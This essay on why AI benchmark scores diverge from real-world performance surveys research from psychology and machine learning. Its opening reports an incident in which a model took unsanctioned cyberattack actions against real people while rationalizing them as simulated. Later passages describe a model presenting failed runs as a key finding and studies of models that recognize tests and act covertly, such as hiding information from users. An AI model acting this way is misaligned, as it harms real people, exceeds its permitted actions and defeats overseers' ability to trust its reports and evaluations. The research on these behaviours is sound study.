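A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the same conclusion as the Mythos 5 replays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, which was deliberately given internet access, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

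Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents pursued only the task they had been given, so it would go too far to conclude that Mythos 5 had a settled goal of doing harm. Anthropic describes the problem as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a person we would call this rationalizing. The goal then partly causes the false belief, so misled experts and misdirected agents can't be neatly separated.

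Anthropic found several possible causes in the training. In some computer-use tasks, flaws made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes and became less common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged it.

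Anthropic had also left out some environments designed to teach the model to stop at a legitimate obstacle, because it worried that they made the model lazy and its employees preferred the version without them. It now considers this a mistake. It compared two versions that shared the first part of their training, scoring each from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more biased reasoning. The version with more of these environments averaged 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The shared starting point had scored 5.2, so both had improved, and the extra environments appear to have helped. However, Anthropic found no single root cause and cannot fully explain why the problem was so severe in this model.

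Anthropic's newer models behave better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models improved through training or because they noticed they were being tested. The harmful runs are also hard to interpret, because in all of them the model had written, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

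## How far do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

Any test can raise the problem Anthropic had in interpreting its simulated exercise. A good result matters only if the model would do as well outside the test, and a simulated network may differ from a real one in ways that change how the model behaves. Psychologists argued about a version of this problem in the 1940s.

### Representative design

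The psychologist Egon Brunswik thought that experimenters took great care in choosing which people to test but very little in choosing which situations to test them in. He argued that researchers who want to generalize to other situations should sample the situations people actually face, just as they sample people to generalize to other people. He called this representative design.

In a study he published in 1944, a student went about her ordinary life for several weeks while an experimenter stopped her at irregular moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates followed the true sizes very closely. A laboratory experiment with a few artificial objects could not have shown that her judgment was good in her normal surroundings. (Brunswik's study had the opposite weakness, since it had only one participant.)

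A test result can depend heavily on how the questions were chosen. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, asked people general-knowledge questions of the kind psychologists usually wrote for studies of confidence. Participants got 52.9 percent right but were 66.7 percent confident on average, which looks like serious overconfidence. When the same people had to say which of two German cities was larger, and the cities came from a random sample, they got 71.7 percent right and were 70.8 percent confident. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the results differed because question writers favor questions on which the usual cues mislead. Some later experiments found overconfidence with random questions too, so selection probably doesn't account for all of the overconfidence.

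A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the demand that it be representative is Brunswik's demand applied to machines. The score is an average over the tasks in the set, so it estimates performance in T only if those tasks are a random sample from T. Distribution shift covers only differences in the tasks, but the estimate also depends on two other conditions that are easy to overlook. The scoring rule must count as failures what users would count as failures, and the system tested must be the one people will use, with the same tools and the same human help.

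Someone also has to decide what T is. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval for choosing fields of work by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Both choices are defensible, but the two benchmarks sample different populations. A law office that wants to know whether a model can draft its contracts would learn little from the overall score on either.

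According to Chasalow and Levy, the statistician Jerzy Neyman dealt with a similar dispute in 1934 by treating representativeness as a property of the sampling method. Under this approach, even a lopsided sample is usable if the researcher knows each unit's chance of being included and weights the results accordingly. Benchmark makers seldom know these probabilities, because they use whatever tasks they can find or commission. Realistic tasks are also expensive, so the samples are small. GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. If a model passes half of the tasks in one field, the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way.

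### Old classifiers and new pictures

The clearest evidence on changed inputs comes from image recognition. ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark in the 2010s, tests how accurately a model assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set.

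The models with the highest scores on the old test set lost slightly less accuracy on the new one than the other models did. They should have lost the most if researchers, who had reused the old set for years, had tuned their models to its particular pictures. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

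Most of the drop seems to have come from a subtle difference in how hard the pictures were. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each picture showed its category, and matched the new pictures to the old ones by the share who said yes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that a share based on a handful of workers is a noisy measure.

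Suppose workers recognize a clear picture 90 percent of the time and an unclear one 50 percent of the time, and seven out of ten workers recognize a certain picture. The chance that this picture is clear is about two-thirds if it comes from a pool in which 80 percent of pictures are clear, but only about a quarter if 40 percent are. Matching pictures from a good pool with pictures from a worse one by the share of workers who recognize them therefore yields a harder set. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7. The difference between the sets is still covariate shift, but it shows how hard it is to sample the same population twice, even when that is the aim.

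Shifts in actual use can be much larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets with data from different hospitals, cameras, countries or periods. A model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3 percent of the time in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa, although its training data included both regions. Another model, for detecting tumors in tissue slides, was about 93 percent accurate on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and about 70 percent on slides from a new one.

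WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so it doesn't show how often a change of hospital or country does this much damage. Koh and colleagues also tested object recognition from cars in different places and judging the tone of restaurant reviews by different users, but left these out because the shift caused no appreciable drop. Like the general-knowledge questions, the benchmark is a selection of cases that go wrong. This is sensible for developing remedies, but it exaggerates how much accuracy typically falls.

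In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of many models before and after a range of shifts, including the satellite images and animal photographs from WILDS. When they plotted the two accuracies on suitably scaled axes, the points for each shift lay close to a straight line, so a model that did better on the original test generally did better after the shift. When this pattern holds, a benchmark is useful for choosing between models, though it remains a poor guide to how well the chosen model will work. The tumor slides were an exception, since models with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals could differ widely at the new one.

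Some models also sit well above the line. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web instead of on ImageNet's labels. It scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, the same as an older model called ResNet-101. On Recht and colleagues' new photographs, CLIP scored 70.1 percent and ResNet-101 scored 64.3 percent. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and ResNet-101 scored 25.2 percent, a gap of 35 points.

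### The same index score, different work

Current language models provide a similar example. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had leading models do tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each earned 65 percent of the required points.

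Their successors also roughly tie on the index. But when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models reached an employee's standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

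A model that scores 65 percent may save less than 65 percent of the labor because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the points it earns may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who did this would have met several of the task's requirements but still produced a worthless result.

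No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. In October it dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If a test set drops each task once a model can do it, models will always look unready. Epoch's figures are good evidence about the remaining tasks, but they don't measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

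The tasks at Epoch's office were more open-ended than typical benchmark questions, and the graders judged qualities that an automatic check would miss. Because both the tasks and the grading differed from the index, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is distribution shift.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separated these two causes for programming by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the standard. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before someone fixed it. The model then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Automatic tests check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

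METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of these problems. The maintainers did not know whether a given patch came from a model or a person. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

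Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests were run on, so different inputs can't explain the gap.

Many of the patches that maintainers rejected were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to check for these problems, so the maintainers were applying a higher standard than the tests did. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, which the tests were supposed to catch but missed because they were incomplete.

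METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, estimates how much more work such patches need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its patches and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and would have needed about 26 minutes of further work each, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. By that rough estimate, a patch that passed the benchmark's tests still left a third of the work to do, though it may well have saved people the rest.

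METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But the maintainers had agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

In METR's smaller comparison, some agents found the human solution in the project's public code repository. METR noticed and discarded those runs. But if the solution was in a model's training data, the test run might show no sign of it.

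Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 150 of them were in a model's training data with their solutions. If the model solves all 150 and 60 percent of the rest, it will score 72 percent on the benchmark, but it would score 60 percent on new tasks. Even if the benchmark tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks in real use, the score is too high because 150 of them were not held out.

Such leaks contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had judged the benchmark fairly clean, with flaws in 5 to 10 percent of its tasks. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that an investigation found design problems and contamination (leaked test items), and that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured software skills. OpenAI had advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3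 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

OpenAI then checked SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its advice. It estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions, while others are so lax that an incomplete solution passes. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger. But if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 percent must be passing some of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were lax, because it guessed the unstated details, or because it had seen the answers before.

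### Two scores for one model

A model's score can also depend on the test setup, even when the tasks and the standard stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

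The earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. MindStudio, a software vendor, says this result also relied on an adapter, which it links to keeping the model's reasoning from one step to the next. It argues that this is fair if products such as ChatGPT normally do the same, but that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favorable conditions.

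Which score is the better guide depends on T. The higher one suits people who use the model through a product that keeps its reasoning, and the lower one suits people who connect it to software that discards the reasoning. Comparing models is harder. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on that setup. Claude Fable 5.2 might score higher with a setup made for Anthropic's models too.

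It seems more accurate to say that the benchmark tested two systems containing the same model than to call the change of setup a shift in inputs. A person would likewise get different results in a memory test with a notebook than without one. The model does receive different text at each step, but the games and what counts as winning are the same.

### Adding a person

Most benchmarks test a model alone, while most users work with it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes for medical advice. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical situations and judged which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a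 search engine.

When the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who consulted those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group on either question.

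Information got lost in two places. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model did mention a relevant condition, they often failed to include it in their answer. The first failure is a distribution shift for the model, because its input was a layperson's partial account instead of the full description. The second is not, because it happened after the model had answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did not reproduce the real participants' failures, so this cheaper test would have missed the problem.

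Programmers are much better placed to judge a model's answers in their own field, but they can still lose time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. This comes close to representative design, because the tasks came from the developers' real work.

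The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Economics experts predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so there was no reason to expect a slowdown from the benchmark scores. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Almost all of them had used language models before, but only 44 percent had used Cursor, the code editor with built-in AI that they mainly relied on in the study. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

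METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown, and METR considers both unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The records therefore lack the tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR thinks the true savings are likely larger than its estimates.

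Letting participants choose their own tasks made the first trial realistic but undermined the second. In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants worked for eight hours with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not withhold tasks from this experiment, but it covers only one task, which METR chose. It also compares only the two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

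Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people's estimates can be. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would have been without AI, and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial's result.

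Time saved on writing code may also be lost later in development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' output of software did not rise to match. With AI agents, one reason was that people had to review the code, and they took longer and asked for changes more often. The performance that matters to a company therefore depends partly on colleagues who never use the model.

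### When the model recognizes the test

Brunswik's student knew that she was taking part in a study, but knowing this is very unlikely to have improved her eyesight. In tests of honesty or restraint, knowing that one is being watched can matter a great deal. For example, a learner driver who checks every mirror during the driving test may not do so a month later.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and records of model behavior came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people.

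If the tests had been a random sample from real use, nobody could have told them apart from real use better than by guessing. Recognition of tests is therefore evidence that the inputs differ, as is the success of a program trained to tell L from T. Here, though, the model itself can notice the difference and act on it, so even slight clues, such as an implausible company name, can greatly change its behavior.

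There is evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied models that sometimes took covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. A low rate of bad behavior in such a test therefore partly reflects the models' awareness of the test, and may understate the rate in real use.

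The effect can also go the other way. The models in Anthropic's simulated security exercise may have attacked more often because they recognized that it was fake. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a developer can't correct the measured rate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Which gaps are distribution shift, and which have shrunk?

The table sorts the gaps by their main cause. The sizes are not comparable with one another, because they measure different things.

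| Main cause | Example | Size of the gap | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | ImageNet models on new photographs | 11 to 14 points | Yes |
| Different standard of success | Patches that pass tests but that maintainers reject (METR) | About 24 points | No, since both judged the same patches |
| Leaked test items | SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | Unknown | No, since the tasks may be typical of T |
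| Changed test setup | GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 29.7 points | Only if we count the setup as part of the input |
| Human in the loop | Members of the public using medical chatbots | At least 60 points | Partly, since people describe symptoms incompletely |
| Model recognizes the test | Covert actions in safety tests | Varies, in either direction | Partly, since something in the input gives the test away |

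Every row would count as distribution shift if we defined *x* to include the setup and the user, and *y* to include the reviewer's opinion, but the term would then no longer help anyone find out why test results differ from real use. For example, collecting more typical programming problems would not help a company whose model writes code that maintainers reject.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. CLIP's accuracy fell about 6 points on Recht and colleagues' photographs, compared with about 12 for ResNet-101. Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent on Epoch's office tasks within weeks of Fable 5.1 scoring 65 percent, though GPT-6.2 Astra did no better on average than its predecessor. Estimates of AI's effect on experienced programmers' speed have moved from a clear slowdown toward a speedup, and METR thinks a larger speedup is likely.

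Evidence on the other gaps is thin or out of date. The newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Up to then, the automatic score had been rising faster than the approval rate, by 9.6 points a year, which would mean the gap was growing. However, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at their release are counted, so it could easily be noise. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their result is weak evidence of how a current model would do, especially one that asked about symptoms a patient had left out.

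Of the gaps between benchmark scores and real performance, the one caused by models recognizing tests is the most likely to widen, because more capable models should be better at telling a test from real use. Better models also make it harder to compare work done with and without them, as METR found when the developers in its study were no longer willing to work without them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they grow.

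## Do people and machines fail in the same domains?

AI-written code passes automated tests more often than it satisfies the people who maintain the software, and chatbots name the right illness more often from a written case than in conversation with the public. These gaps fit the popular idea that people and machines alike become skilled where tasks are well defined, patterns repeat and feedback is prompt, and do badly elsewhere. If that is right, AI will be unreliable in the same fields as human experts.

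### The case for a shared limit

The journalist David Epstein popularized the terms "kind" and "wicked" in *Range* (2019), a book about the advantages of broad experience. He defines a wicked domain as one where the rules may be unclear or incomplete, patterns may not repeat, and feedback is often late, inaccurate or both. This definition is broader than either of Hogarth's because it includes unclear rules as well as bad feedback.

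Epstein applies the distinction between kind and wicked environments to machines too. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that the more a skill depends on recognizing patterns or repeating movements, the more likely machines are to take it over. He described AI that relies on big data as "built for chess", because it reproduces what worked in the past. According to *Book review range by David Epstein*, the book lists AI's achievements in order from chess through Jeopardy and StarCraft to driving, and notes that this order also runs from kind to wicked. IBM's Watson won at Jeopardy and then disappointed in cancer care. An oncologist quoted in *Range* explains that we know the answers in Jeopardy, but cancer researchers are still working out the right questions. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Epstein that AI systems are like savants because they need stable structures and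 narrow worlds.

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, states the idea more carefully as the "stable-world principle", which is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He bases the boundary on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a lottery, someone can list every possible future state and its consequences, while in a large world the list is incomplete or changes unexpectedly.

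In one of his examples, a parent must choose whether to let a child swim in a river or climb trees. The record covers many hundreds of children and includes one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbor's child. With that accident added to the record, the river still looks safer than the trees, but no sensible parent would choose the river. The record describes the river before the crocodile arrived, so L no longer matches T.

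In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Gigerenzer extends the principle to every algorithm that uses the past to predict a future that cannot be determined. This is the strongest form of the claim that people and machines share a limit. A person's experience and a program's training data are both samples of the past, and no amount of practice or computing power lets a learner discover a change that the sample does not contain.

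Both Gigerenzer and Epstein think the limit is tighter for machines than for people, though. Gigerenzer argues that human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty. Epstein cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that people and machines often have opposite strengths, and expects people to contribute most to the broadest problems. They therefore predict that the same fields will be hard for people and machines, but that people will keep an advantage in them. Epstein doesn't predict that AI will stop at any particular point, so one success in a messy field would not refute him.

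### Professions with and without expertise

The best-known evidence about people is a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau. As Kahneman and Klein recount, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

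Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups. Expertise was favored by predictable outcomes, long experience, good feedback, and judging things that don't change. A grain inspector can look at the same sample again or have another inspector check it, while a psychiatrist's patient may have changed by the next appointment.

But the professions on the second list have different problems. Stockbrokers have few valid cues to learn. The decisions of admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors determine whose outcomes can be observed, which is called the selective labels problem. Intelligence analysts, like psychotherapists and finance professionals, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman thought this mixture was especially likely to cause overconfidence,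 because success at the short-term task makes people feel qualified for the long-term one.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors can be expert with hard data, such as the money customers owe, but much less so with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Comparing professions is therefore rather crude, since "medicine" or "auditing" covers some tasks that a person does well and others that the same person does badly.

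Long-term political forecasting is a clear example of human failure. Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment rather than the experts. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Each had a roughly even chance of being female, so the chance that all three would be male was about one in eight, and no political expertise could have helped a forecaster in 1870 predict the outcome.

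That argument is persuasive for forecasts over decades, but poor results from experts can't prove that a task is impossible, because there may be weak cues that experts miss. Tetlock himself later ran the Good Judgment Project, which identified amateurs, called "superforecasters", whose forecasts were unusually accurate. Most of these forecasts were on questions that would be resolved within about a year.

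### Simple formulas and weak cues

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violent behavior. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), repeated the comparison with 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were better in eight. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. The mechanical method had a large advantage on tasks such as predicting college performance, job turnover, suicide attempts, juvenile delinquency and the length of a psychiatric hospital stay.

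These tasks belong largely to the professions on Shanteau's second list, and formulas did as well as the experts or better in 128 of the 136 studies. If people and machines shared a limit, we would expect the formulas to fail there too. The results are even stronger evidence against the idea that people keep an advantage over machines in messy fields.

Kahneman and Klein give two reasons for the advantage. The first is that statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues. Suppose a sign predicts a patient's outcome correctly 55 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 percent. With *n* cases, the margin of error on the sign's success rate is about 1/√*n*, so it takes about 400 cases to tell this sign from a useless one. A clinician who sees one such case a week would need almost eight years to see that many, and would have to remember them all. A sign that is right 80 percent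 of the time stands out after about 11 cases, which is why people usually find strong cues without help.

The other reason is consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed how much this matters in a 1970 study. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using 861 independently diagnosed patients. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's own judgments from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

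This is possible because each formula, though it had learned only from one clinician's judgments, captured what the clinician did on average and left out the day-to-day variation. Suppose a clinician's average policy, applied the same way every time, would correlate 0.40 with the true diagnosis. If the clinician's actual judgments correlate 0.80 with that policy and the rest is random, their correlation with the diagnosis is only 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, while the formula's is the full 0.40.

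The outcomes were hard to predict even with formulas, which were often wrong, though less often than the experts. Noise limits how accurately anyone can predict from the same information, and people fall further short of that limit than formulas do.

Formulas also do better than people in highly predictable settings, such as running an airport's automatic trains, where people fail because their attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein conclude that machines have a large advantage where validity is very low and where it is very high. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale on which machines do steadily worse as environments go from kind to wicked.

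The 136 studies support only limited conclusions. Comparing an expert with a formula requires a record of how the cases turned out, so the review covers noisy fields in which outcomes are available. It also excluded predictions about anything other than people, such as horse races and the weather. A formula needs conditions that Kahneman and Klein call stringent, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. The last condition concerns instability, which is Gigerenzer's concern, rather than noise.

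### Forecasting flu, storms and world events

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, a program that estimated how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers analyzed 50 million search terms and chose 45 variables. They trained the program on data from 2003 to 2007, and it learned that flu is common in winter and rare in summer. Swine flu then arrived in the spring of 2009, and the estimates were too low for months. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, but the estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the program down in 2015.

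Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single number, the most recent week's share of flu-related visits, as its prediction for this week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 9 percent on average and Google Flu Trends by 20 percent. If 4 percent of visits were for flu, those errors would be about 0.4 and 0.8 of a percentage point.

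The rule works because its L is last week, which resembles this week even during an unusual epidemic. If cases rise by 20 percent a week, the rule's forecast for the next week is 17 percent too low, even if the rise comes at an unusual time of year. Its forecast for four weeks ahead would be 52 percent too low. Gigerenzer reports a contest with this pattern. None of several more complex models beat the rule at one to two weeks, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks.

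This is good evidence that old data can mislead a complex model, but we can't learn much from it about how people and machines compare. The comparison included no human forecasters, and the one-number rule is itself an algorithm, even if psychology inspired it. Gigerenzer also mentions that simple algorithms usually match complex ones at predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes and how families at risk will fare. He attributes this to instability, but noise would have the same effect. If most of the variation in an outcome is random, a complex model can't predict it much better than a simple one that uses the obvious cues.

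Hurricanes are harder to classify under the shared-limit claim. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the news agency AFP reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

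Weather forecasting was arguably always a kind environment, and Hogarth himself used it as an example of good conditions for learning. But no two storms are alike, and listing every possible state of the atmosphere would be as hopeless as listing every possible election. The relation between today's weather and tomorrow's is what stays the same. If we call a world stable only after a program succeeds in it, the stable-world principle can never be wrong. The principle needs a separate measure of stability, such as how quickly a model's accuracy decays as its training data age.

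Political and economic events come closer to what Epstein and Gigerenzer have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and language models estimate the probability of future events, so no answers can leak into the training data. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for question difficulty.

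The models had been improving steadily, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of uncertainty, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to the present one. Even in 2025, the best model was much closer to the superforecasters than to someone guessing. Most of these questions are short-range, however, and doing well on them doesn't show that a program could pass Tetlock's original test, on which people failed over many years.

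### Tasks that come with a check

AI researchers have their own account of where machines do well, which starts from feedback. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but checking whether it is healthy would take years.

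His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks quality
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them

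Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He asks how far an AI can practice something. The environment must be resettable (the program can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one).

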